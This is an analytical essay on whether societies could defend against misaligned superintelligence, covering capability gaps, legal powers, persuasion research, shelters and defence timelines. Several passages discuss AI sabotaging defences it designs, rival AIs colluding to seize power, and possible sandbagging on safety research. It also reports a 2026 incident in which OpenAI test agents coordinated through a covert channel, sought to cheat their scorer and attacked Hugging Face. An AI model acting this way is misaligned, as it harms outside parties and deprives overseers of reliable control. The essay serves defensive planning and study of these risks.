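Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the most advanced AI, even during an intelligence explosion, a period when AIs rapidly improve other AIs. He thinks six months is probably too far behind. The more powerful AI might find an attack that the defenders' AI had missed, or a way to undermine its countermeasures.

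He adds that at least one of the competing AIs would have to be trustworthy, and he expects the extra work to ensure this to delay a company by more than three months. A company that started two months behind and spent four months on this work would end up six months behind, which is too far by his standard.

Tom Davidson, who researches how quickly AI might advance, replied that a takeover and the defences against it both require physical infrastructure that takes years to roll out, so a six-month delay seems fine to him. He also concluded that if defences still work when they lag slightly, a world where only one company solves alignment is much safer than it looks, and merging every company into a single project is a mistake.

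The two disagree partly about how much can happen in six months. As a rough guide, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months.

| Lead | Difference in task length at that pace | If progress ran ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | About 80 times |
| 6 months | 2.4 times | About 7,000 times |

The last column extrapolates the trend far beyond the evidence, and an AI's power does not grow in exact proportion to the length of the tasks it can do. The table still shows why Kokotajlo attaches his condition to the intelligence explosion. At today's pace, the defenders' AI would be somewhat worse at the same kinds of task, but at ten times the pace it might not understand what its opponent was doing. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of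 an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, and Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, puts it at about 20%. Even Erdil's figure is high enough that a society should not plan only for a slow race.

Davidson's argument depends on what the attacker has to build. Suppose the attacker needs 30 months to produce a robot army. The defenders' AI reaches the same level six months after the attacker and needs 18 months to equip the country's buildings, so it finishes six months before the army is ready. But if the attacker can use existing laboratories to release a pathogen after four months, the defenders won't have started. The argument therefore only works against an AI like Consensus-1, which builds for years before it attacks.

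A lead in AI also matters more for some defences than for others. People can schedule the installation of lamps and filters with an AI that is a year behind, or with none. A respirator remains as effective when the attacker's AI improves, unless that AI designs a biological or chemical agent that gets around it. A lead matters much more in cyber-defence, because a defender's AI that finds only the easier flaws leaves the harder ones open. A society that expects its AI to lag should therefore rely more on physical equipment and less on defences that require the better AI.

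### What the current gaps measure

The leading companies are now close in AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both released in November 2026, were level on Epoch AI's index of general capability, according to Zvi, and three points apart on another index. Kokotajlo would like to see this kind of competition, but nobody knows whether it would last through an intelligence explosion.

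Cities and small countries cannot count on access to those companies' models, so how far downloadable models lag behind may matter more to them. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. AISI more recently put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. The two figures measure different skills at different times, so they don't show that the gap has grown.

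Both estimates probably overstate the strength of the defenders' position. Developers can train a model to do well on published tests without making it equally good at unfamiliar work. The figures also compare released models, while companies have stronger ones they have not released, and an AI that acted against its developers might be one of these. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by a non-profit that tests advanced AI, mentions a "highly-persistent internal model" at OpenAI that its investigators could not query.

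Defenders would also have far fewer computers. A city might run 100 copies of a model while the attacker runs a million copies of a slightly better one.

Slow purchasing can add more delay than the gap between models. If a downloadable model is five months behind the most capable models when it is released, and a city takes another 18 months to test, approve and install it, the city's defences are 23 months behind. Cutting those 18 months to three would reduce the lag to eight months. A planner should therefore measure the lag of the AI that runs each defence, including the time since its last upgrade.

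Theft could suddenly close a gap in AI capability. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the AI safety researcher argues that the leading companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. A theft would give the most capable AI a second owner but would not create an independent defender, because the stolen copy would be misaligned if the original was.

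### Whether the AI would sabotage the defences

A small gap helps little if the AIs that design the defences deliberately make them ineffective. Demski warned that allied AIs could produce poor versions of any technology that threatened them, and this warning applies even when people give the orders. Viliam, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, imagined an AI that invents a virus slightly different from the rest and then supplies filters that stop every virus except that one.

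Davidson wondered whether an AI could fail at such work without revealing itself, and he proposed a test. OpenBrain's employees would ask their AI for the 50 most promising defence projects, and human experts would draw up their own list of 50 without seeing the AI's. If the experts have a great idea that the AI left out, that is some evidence of misalignment. The company could then train the AI to stop holding back and hope the training carries over to other tasks.

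Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to OpenAI. He thinks that if outside experts listed the ten best ways to stop the company's leaders from gaining unaccountable power, OpenAI might well be doing none of them. Few people would treat this as proof of bad intent, because people disagree about what the company should do. An AI could similarly put money and publicity into many defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop it. Some employees would conclude that the AI was evil, but they could not convince enough of the others.

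A deliberate omission could easily escape notice. Suppose an honest AI would miss each of the experts' 50 ideas 10% of the time, because experts and AIs see problems differently. It would miss five on average, and often seven or eight. An AI that left out the two most dangerous ideas on purpose would miss about seven on average. Repeating the test on other subjects might not help, because the AI has no reason to hold back on those.

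Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who writes about AI takeover, thought the analogy made employees look too weak. He expected that pressure to reform from the American government and nearly all of civil society would have a substantial effect on OpenAI, and he thought a whole company would have similar influence over its own AI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company where everyone distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried junior staff. They ended up much closer, though they still disagreed about whether managers would be suspicious enough to use such a test. Davidson himself thought OpenBrain was unlikely to make that much effort.

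Training an AI to stop holding back could instead teach it to sabotage more cleverly. Christiano argued in a series of lectures in November 2026 that models trained to get high scores increasingly cheat, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* team, suggested that it matters more whether people can learn to judge an AI's alignment at all. A misaligned AI would then have to hide its own methods of evaluating other AIs, which could seriously constrain it if it were only somewhat superhuman.

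There is little direct evidence of sabotage. Zvi reports in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A model that was sabotaging the research might underperform, but so would an honest model with less practice at this kind of work.

Inspectors have a better chance of detecting sabotage in a finished product than in a list of ideas. They can blow particles of many sizes through a filter and count how many get through, or fly unannounced drones at an interceptor system. They should choose samples at random and use instruments that the AI did not design. A vaccine or a large program is harder to check, because it can pass thousands of tests and still fail in one rare case that its designer chose. The sabotage objection is therefore stronger against complex defences than against simple ones.

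### Whether rival AIs would join forces

Several capable AIs might not protect anyone if they all preferred to work with each other. Finnveden thinks that if there are multiple misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they will probably be able and willing to overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils".

Davidson asked why AIs planning a coup would ally with each other instead of with some group of people. A single AI that changed sides could expose all the others, and people can openly offer it a reward. Courts and contracts would help make human promises believable. An AI planning a coup would be breaking the law and lying, so its partners would have less reason to trust it. He compared this to revolutions, in which the victors often turn on each other.

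The size of the reward matters more to some AIs than to others. Suppose three AIs are considering a takeover that has a 60% chance of success, and would share the world equally if it worked. Each can expect 20% of the world on average (60% of a third). An AI that always wants more would refuse a guaranteed 1%. GideonF, another commenter, suggested that people might offer 80% for help against the other AIs. The AI should accept that offer if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that people will keep their promise.

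A less greedy AI might be almost as happy with a little as with a lot. Suppose it values a third of the world at 95 and 1% at 90, with failure worth 0. The takeover is then worth 57 to it, so it should accept an offer of 1% if it thinks the chance of receiving it is above 63%. Davidson pointed out that only a few people would have to agree to give it such a small share.

Finnveden supports offering deals, but he doesn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover by widely deployed AIs that are far smarter than people and want large amounts of resources. He puts the chance that people would make a credible offer of a large share of all future resources below 50%, even if such an offer would prevent a takeover. AIs might not need to trust each other's promises if they could arrange for each to keep some power after the takeover. A few sympathetic people, by contrast, could not give an AI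 legal rights that later governments would be unlikely to take away, although they might give it a large sum in bitcoin.

He also worried that people would not know which AI was telling the truth once the rivals began accusing each other. Davidson thought some evidence would remain easy to understand, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of its developer's computers. A careful conspirator might avoid plans that would leave such evidence.

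Ruthenis, who thinks people could not enforce any deal with a superintelligence, considered asking it for tools to check that it was keeping its word. He is certain that it would sabotage the tools. He argues that even a mathematical proof would not protect people, because the AI could exploit bugs in the program that checks the proof or mistakes in how people understand what it proves. This is a strong reason never to rely on tools from the party being inspected, but a weaker argument against relying on tools that people already have.

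Deals could also make a conspiracy harder to keep secret. If three AIs each have a 20% chance of accepting a reward to inform on the others, there is a 49% chance that at least one will. With 1,200 AIs, even a 0.5% chance each gives a 99.8% chance of at least one informer. But these figures assume that the AIs decide independently, and copies of one model may all respond to an offer in the same way.

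### What the Hugging Face agents did together

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about how AIs coordinate in practice. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models using tens of thousands of agents (AIs that carry out tasks on their own), which were supposed to work separately. Some were accidentally given impossible tasks. While looking for a way to cheat, agents discovered that they could leave each other messages through a shared store of software.

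METR reports that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about the program that would score their work.

The agents were surprisingly organised. One took on the role of coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Agents developed rules for who owned a task and who could veto an action. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing the test, because the results would help the group.

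More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. They reasoned that it would help the group's research, and they showed a general inclination to help their peers. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong copy of METR's report, noted that one agent judged the activity to be malicious and decided not to participate. This is some evidence that copies of a model can decide differently, but not often enough for anyone to rely on informers. The agents also came from at least two models, so shared weights cannot fully explain their cooperation.

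The agents' conspiracy had serious weaknesses. They never found a general way to fool the scoring program, and they spent much of their effort trying to get around a check that OpenAI hadn't switched on. They sometimes came into conflict. Activity dropped when many of the agents' runs ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators.

METR's evidence is also incomplete. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and so many long transcripts that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI limited the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report notes every removal that mattered to the conclusions.

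Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks only for himself, sees the incident as a serious warning. According to the summary that introduces his lectures, the agents followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but they did not view humans as obstacles or have the ambition to take full control. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he says that this and similar incidents have caused "very small-scale harms", but that far more powerful systems might cause irreversible ones. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, also calls the attack a major warning shot.

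In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers who say they have no special knowledge of AI see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They argue that the agents had learned these tactics in training, where undetected cheating earned rewards. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, an almost unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured test environment, and deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products.

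These facts make a similar attack by an ordinary commercial product less likely, but they are less reassuring about an attacker who can switch off the safeguards, such as a hostile government, or about an AI that has escaped from its developer. Whether the agents acted of their own volition also matters little to the owner of a hacked computer. A commenter on the investigator's essay offered a simpler explanation than a desire for power: the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and communication and concealment helped. If that is right, AIs could work together against a defence without any long-term plan or hostility to people.

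The incident is weaker evidence about Finnveden's fear that rival AIs would divide the world between them. These agents had similar goals, and one agent's success did not reduce what the others could have, whereas three superintelligences with conflicting goals would have much more to disagree about.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but they shared a service that nobody had designed to keep them apart. If a city uses one AI to operate its sensors and another to check the results, inspectors should therefore look for shared storage, update servers and accounts through which the two could communicate. They should also count approvals from ten copies of one model as a single approval.

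### What the law allows a defensive AI to do

The law might keep even a capable and loyal AI from acting in time. Barten and Martin point out that an AI that obeys its owners would also have to obey the law, because its owners would be liable for what it did. They describe five legal forms a defensive AI could take.

| Form | What it could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' computers | Few legal powers outside those computers |
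| Police | Stop an AI that is breaking the law | No power before an offence or outside its own territory |
| Army | Act against foreign attackers | The laws of war; usually no power over its own citizens; may start a war |
| Security service | Carry out secret operations at home and abroad | Discovery may lead to escalation |
| Sovereign | Take over the work of a government, or closely advise its leader | The constitution; the AI may need its own democratic mandate |

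A hostile AI has none of these limits. It can copy itself to hacked servers, and it can pay people with stolen money or manipulate them into helping. A defensive AI may gain advantages from acting legally, including public trust, a budget and the cooperation of the authorities. Barten and Martin do not claim to know which side gains more. They note that giving defensive AIs wider powers could threaten citizens, and that an AI that broke the law to protect people might provoke a backlash.

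A dangerous AI is much easier to stop if its owner agrees that it is out of control, because the owner can then authorise others to stop it. It is harder if the owner wants the AI to take over, perhaps because they think it would govern better, or if, like OpenBrain's leaders, the owner does not believe the AI is a threat.

A court can let defenders act on privately owned computers without the owners' consent. In 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to remove malicious programs from hundreds of such computers in the United States without first asking the owners. This is a limited precedent, because the operation dealt with a known type of program inside one country.

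Legislators could prepare for faster emergencies by deciding in advance when a city may disconnect an AI service without its owner's consent, for how long, and which judge must review the decision. But a national government that relied on a misaligned AI might declare a city's independent AI to be the threat and use such a power to order it disconnected. A safer law would let cities cut their own connections to an outside system, but would not let the national government remotely switch off the filters, sensors and interceptors that protect those cities.

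## Check whether the public will want, pay for and finish the defences in time

A city that can legally run its own filters, sensors and interceptors still needs voters who will pay for them and residents who will use them. Buterin's third precondition is that the attacker has not destroyed this will to defend. In the essay that Kokotajlo reposted with his comments, Buterin imagines an AI that persuades a critical mass of people that they don't need defences against it and that anyone who builds them is a criminal. Viliam, a commenter, suggested that the AI could work more quietly, by making disaster preparation look low-status and distracting people with culture wars.

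An attacker that wants a city to stay undefended only has to persuade people to keep doing nothing. A planner therefore has to ask whether AI could talk a society out of protecting itself, and whether the society would finish its defences if nobody interfered.

### Two remedies and a fallback

Buterin's first remedy is a less uniform information ecosystem. If everyone gets news and advice from one source, whoever controls it can mislead everyone at once. He thinks the internet is already breaking up into smaller communities, and he welcomes this despite the chaos. If five AI assistants have equal shares of users and one is hostile, it can directly reach only 20% of people, and the other four can contradict it. But a divided public may take longer to agree that an alarm is real.

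His second remedy is an AI that runs on a person's own device and is explicitly loyal to that person. He gives the example of Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone for suspicious links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. Demand for protection against scams could create a market for better versions. Buterin imagines people facing a superintelligent persuader with the help of an analyser only slightly less intelligent than the persuader.

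He admits that getting everyone to adopt such tools would be very difficult on the timeline of *AI 2027*. As a fallback, he would equip only the politicians, officials and programmers who make the decisions, many of whom already consult several AIs. This could be enough for defences that officials can order, such as a stock of respirators, but it helps less with those that need the public's cooperation, such as staying at home after a positive test.

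Kokotajlo replied that the analyser would not exist. In the race ending, none of OpenBrain's rivals has an AI that is both trustworthy and nearly as capable. The leading Chinese company might have a capable AI, but that AI is misaligned too, and American leaders would not trust a Chinese analyser anyway. He also expects that nobody could build such tools before 2028, when OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

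The companies' models are closer in capability today than in the story, so a rival analyser is easier to imagine. However, its task may be harder than Buterin suggests. A tool can catch a false claim by checking it against the evidence, but Agent-5 wins officials over with excellent advice, most of which would pass a fact-check. The analyser would have to work out why the AI was giving the advice and where that advice would eventually lead.

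### What the persuasion experiments found

The best evidence on how well AI persuades comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

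The human persuaders had a strong incentive to try hard, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

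| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to people. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person compared with the control group, and the AI raised them by 21 pence.

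The AI seems to have won by providing more information. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Unfortunately, inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

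Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

### From one conversation to a whole society

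These results show that AI can be more persuasive than expert strangers in a text conversation, but not that it can change a whole society's mind. The participants were paid to take part, they read what their partner wrote, and nobody argued the other side. If an AI held one such conversation with each of a tenth of a country's adults, average opinion would shift by about 1.3 points at first, and the shift would shrink to about 0.2 points after several months.

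An assistant that people consult every day has far more opportunities to shift opinion, and nobody knows how the effects of repeated conversations combine. If people had one conversation a month and each added 1.9 lasting points, opinion would move by about 23 points in a year. If each conversation only renewed the effect of the last, the shift would never be much larger than the original 13 points. Planners should therefore pay more attention to how many people rely on one company's assistant than to how eloquent it is.

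The throughput result suggests that a simple program could defend people by cutting every incoming argument to about 50 words and delivering it at human typing speed. The program could be much less intelligent than the persuader. It might not stop a superintelligence, which could also choose better words. People would also have to leave it switched on, even though they mostly like fast, detailed answers.

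Knowing an issue well offers only a little protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew a lot and 7.0 among those who knew little. Officials given an analyser under Buterin's fallback would therefore need to use it even on subjects they understood well.

Defenders can persuade people too. A health ministry could use the same models to explain why residents should keep a respirator at home. Family doctors may be even more persuasive, because the experiments tested only persuasion by strangers. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies supplying the models could decide which positions the models will argue for. A ministry that relied on a hostile supplier's model would be unable to make its case when it needed to warn the public.

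### Do societies build defences before a disaster?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, questioned in the comments on Kokotajlo's post whether defensive AI would stay ahead of destructive AI. He asked why nobody had built an AI in advance to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, the delusions that some people develop while talking to chatbots. He added that even after COVID-19, governments had not invested massively in fast defences or even shut down gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous.

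The American government did suspend federal funding for some of this research in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. If anything, the delay supports Yudkowsky's argument, although scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory.

The repair of the millennium bug is a better counterexample. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would have confused 2000 with 1900. Companies and governments fixed most of the important ones in time. The US Department of Commerce estimated the cost at about $100 billion for the United States alone. The companies and governments knew when the failure would come, and each expected to suffer from its own broken software. An AI attack has no known date, and much of the harm from a building's bad air falls on people who don't own the building.

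Civil shelters are closer to the defences that Buterin wants, because governments built them against an attack that might never come. Switzerland introduced its first shelter rules on 4 October 1963, according to Swissinfo, and 43 years later, in 2006, it had 8.6 million places, enough for 114% of its population. Finland has required shelters by law since 1958. Reuters' *Finland counted its bomb shelters and found 50,500 of them* (2023) reports that, 65 years after that law, the shelters can hold 4.8 million of the country's 5.5 million people, or about 87%.

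Both countries put most of the burden on people who were already paying for construction. In Finland, anyone who puts up a residential, office or industrial building larger than 1,200 square metres must include a shelter, according to Defence24. swissfederalism.ch's *New brochure on population shelters* describes a similar Swiss duty for new homes in areas with too few shelters. The owners must pay to build, equip and maintain a shelter or contribute to the cost of other shelters, and municipalities must provide public shelters where there still aren't enough shelter spaces.

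Swissinfo says the new contribution is 1,400 Swiss francs for each missing place. At that price, all 8.6 million places would have cost about 12 billion francs, or 280 million a year over 43 years. That is around 31 francs a year for each of today's nine million residents. A rich country can easily afford this, and most residents never get a separate bill for it.

Shelters were still an easier case than clean air or pathogen sensors. They protect the people who live above them, so owners benefit directly from what they pay for, and a family can use its shelter as a storeroom or playroom in the meantime. The Cold War also gave Switzerland and Finland a visible enemy that could not talk to every household each day.

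The same legal method would be too slow for air cleaning. If 1.5% of a country's buildings are new each year, a rule that applies only to new buildings would cover 15% of all buildings after ten years. A government that needed to move faster would have to require changes to existing buildings, which owners notice and resent much more.

Coverage figures also don't show local shortages or ageing equipment. Switzerland has more shelter places than residents, but five cantons had too few, according to Le News' *Swiss government wants to invest in bomb shelters* (2024). Swissinfo reports that ventilation units in the smallest private shelters are more than 40 years old and no longer made. In Finland, a study of 245 inspection records, described by IEU Monitoring (2025), found a small number of shelters that owners could not get ready within the 72 hours the law allows. That limit would be short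 enough for a slow epidemic but far too long for a drone attack launched from nearby.

Sweden's 64,000 shelters have room for about seven million people, and *Good to know about civil defence shelters*, from the national civil defence agency (Myndigheten för civilt försvar), explains that they were never meant to cover everyone. A planner should therefore ask how many people the government aims to cover, how many places exist now, and how many of those places inspectors have recently tested.

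### Why shared protection lacks money

A hypothetical café owner could clean the café's air for €1,000 a year. The owner would save €300 from fewer staff sick days, while customers and the people they would otherwise have infected would gain €3,000. The total benefit would be more than three times the cost, but the owner would lose €700 a year. Clean air depends on everyone's combined effort, so each owner can also hope that the neighbours will provide it. A subsidy of more than €700 a year or a legal duty would solve the problem.

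Politicians face a similar incentive. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Successful preparation earns less gratitude than relief because the people it protects never learn that they were in danger. The Swiss civil protection office, quoted by Swissinfo, acknowledges that "in peacetime, spending on war scenarios is not very popular".

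American biodefence budgets fit this pattern. For 2024, Congress provided about $1 billion for developing medical countermeasures, $825 million for buying new ones and $980 million for the national stockpile of emergency medical supplies, a total of about $8 per American. Other departments also fund biodefence, but these are the main civilian funds for the drugs and equipment that people would receive. In March 2022, after two years of COVID-19, President Biden asked for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, or more than $50 per person a year, but Congress did not approve it. In August 2025, the health department began winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million.

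Private money could fill part of the gap. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience". It did not say how it would divide the money between them or when it would spend it. A reusable respirator for every American would cost about $10 billion at $30 each, which is less than half of the commitment. But most of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so funding for public defences could shrink if OpenAI's shares lost value.

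Governments can also pass the cost to households. In a campaign that ran into January 2026, the Dutch government sent a booklet to all of the country's roughly 8.5 million households, advising them to prepare for 72 hours without help. This is cheap and quick, and it covers the first days of a blackout. It does little for families who cannot afford extra food or have nowhere to keep it. Other households may not follow the advice, so a planner should survey what people have at home.

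### How long the work takes

Even a society that can pay for its defences needs time to finish them. The next table uses the example of a country of 60 million people that starts work in January 2027. The production rates and numbers of workers are assumptions, so planners should replace them with local figures.

| Defence | Assumptions | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators for 5 million essential workers | Six months to sign contracts, then a million a month | End of 2027 |
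| Large spare transformers | Two to four years from order to delivery | 2029 to 2031 |
| Reusable respirators for everyone | The same production rate | Mid-2032 |
| Air cleaning in 27 million homes and other buildings | 20,000 installers, each fitting one building per working day | Early 2033 |
| Formal proofs for a million lines of critical code | 200 specialists working at the rate of the seL4 project | 2037 |
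| A vaccine against a new pathogen | 100 to 326 days to develop, then about a year to make and give the doses | Only after an attack |

AI could speed up some of these defences far more than others. If it did 90% of the work on the proofs, the specialists would finish in a year, though old industrial controllers would still need replacing. AI would not install many filters until there were robots that could do the work. Laboratories can shorten the wait for a vaccine by testing prototypes against whole virus families in advance, but they can't finish a vaccine for a pathogen they have never seen.

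Forecasts of AI progress differ enough to change the whole plan. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. By then, all essential workers but only about 30% of the population would have respirators, and a similar share of buildings would have clean air. If superintelligence arrived at the start of 2030, about half the population would have respirators and about half of buildings would have clean air. In a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That would leave time to finish everything even if work began ten years late, but the survey predates most of the recent progress.

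A forecast's median date is a poor deadline, because the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen before it as after. Suppose there is a 15% chance each year that an AI able to carry out such an attack appears. A defence that takes one year has an 85% chance of being ready first, while one that takes six years has a 38% chance. The country should start the slow projects immediately and divide them into stages that each protect someone when finished. For example, cleaning the air in every hospital and apartment block in one city is more useful than delivering half the parts for every building in the country.

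### Using the time before a capability spreads

Planners can sometimes foresee a threat. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposes that societies use what she calls an adaptation buffer. This is the period between when the most advanced models gain a dangerous ability and when almost anyone can use it. The first model with that ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner writes that it is often only a couple of years before the same ability runs on a laptop with a good gaming chip.

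She argues against trying to keep such abilities from ever spreading. Inspectors can control nuclear weapons partly because bombs need a lot of enriched uranium. If bombs needed less each year, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a plot of land, and AI presents a similar problem. She therefore supports restrictions, such as delaying the release of downloadable models, only to lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because defenders can start earlier. Her suggestions for using the time include training infrastructure companies, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment.

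The buffer can be too short even for the respirators in the table. AISI estimates that downloadable models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which would not be enough time. If forecasters gave a year's warning and governments delayed downloadable versions by another year, a six-month buffer would grow to 30 months. That would be enough time for all the essential workers' respirators and some of the transformers.

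Toner thinks the buffer has already begun for biology, because companies' own tests suggested that models would soon help novices create known pathogens. She does not expect the strategy to work reliably if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together. She also limits the strategy to misuse by people. A misaligned AI has its abilities as soon as its developer finishes training it, so it could pose a threat before those abilities spread.

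### Delaying superintelligence by agreement

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, which arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The extra ten years would be enough to complete the defences in the table, which would otherwise be half-finished.

The agreement would work by controlling AI chips, as a contributor explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies can design or make the most advanced chips. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. In the mid-2030s, both countries would stop advancing AI once it was about as capable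 as the best human experts, then use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

Plan A would also supply something Kokotajlo thought Buterin's argument lacked, because it requires companies to publish their research and lets others catch up. Several companies in several countries would then have AIs of similar ability, and voters and politicians would consult trustworthy AI advisers, which are close to Buterin's analysers. Kokotajlo's objection to the analysers therefore applies mainly to a fast race and would be much weaker if governments slowed the race down.

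But the plan needs the political will that Yudkowsky doubts. The scenario assumes American leaders make only good decisions. According to 80,000 Hours, its authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers who can still publish freely might discover a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, which inspectors of giant data centres would miss. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. The scenario also includes measures to slow such research.

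Agreements can also collapse. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country should therefore treat a delay as extra time for work it has already started. If it waits for a treaty before ordering equipment, it will most likely have neither the treaty nor the equipment.

### Defences that pay off without a takeover

Many people doubt that a superintelligence will attack anyone, so a programme that needs their taxes has to benefit them in other ways. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* accepts that people may misuse AI but warns that extraordinary measures are extremely costly. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also published by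 the institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually and that governments should concentrate on resilience.

Several defences meet this standard. A spare transformer is useful after a storm or a fire, stored water helps when a main bursts, and better software protects against ordinary criminals. The case for air cleaning is weaker because the randomised trials in care homes found little or no reduction in everyday infections. Its supporters would have to show that stronger equipment prevents more of them, or justify it as insurance against a catastrophe.

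Suppose air cleaning costs €100 per person a year and saves €60 in ordinary illness. Taxpayers then pay €40 per person for that insurance against a catastrophe. At €1 million per life, which is less than many governments use, the programme is worth buying if it cuts each person's risk of dying in a catastrophe by at least one in 25,000 a year. If it saves nothing on ordinary illness, it has to cut that risk by at least one in 10,000. Someone who thinks the total risk of dying from engineered pathogens, with or without AI, is one in 100,000 a year should refuse the filters in both cases, but could still vote for the transformers and the water tanks.

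## Check whether the defenders could sustain a long war

A country could pass every earlier check and still face an enemy that keeps attacking. In Kokotajlo's example, France's power grid and networks might resist even superintelligent hacking, which would stop Consensus-1 from shutting the country down remotely. But to win the war, France would also have to defeat Consensus-1's huge force of robots and drones, built in both the United States and China. By then, those two economies would be by far the largest and most advanced in the world because of an industrial explosion, which is very fast growth driven by robots building more robots and factories.

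Kokotajlo also believes offence generally beats defence with AI. If he is right, France would gain little from fighting on its own ground. He challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario, running to 2035, in which misaligned AIs win the trust of political and business leaders but fail to take over. He predicted Buterin would run into problems when he had to describe who built each defence and when.

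The France argument assumes that production decides long wars and that one side's production could grow far faster than the other's. Some historical evidence suggests that production matters, but no economy has yet grown as fast as the argument requires.

### What predicts the winner

Scholars have often measured a country's power by adding up what it has, such as its output, steel, soldiers and people. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that this overrates large, poor countries, because it ignores what they must spend on feeding, policing and protecting their own people. Only the surplus is available for a war. Beckley estimates this surplus by multiplying a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, by its GDP per person. If two countries each produce $1 trillion a year, but one has 50 million people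 and the other has a billion, the first scores 20 times higher on his measure.

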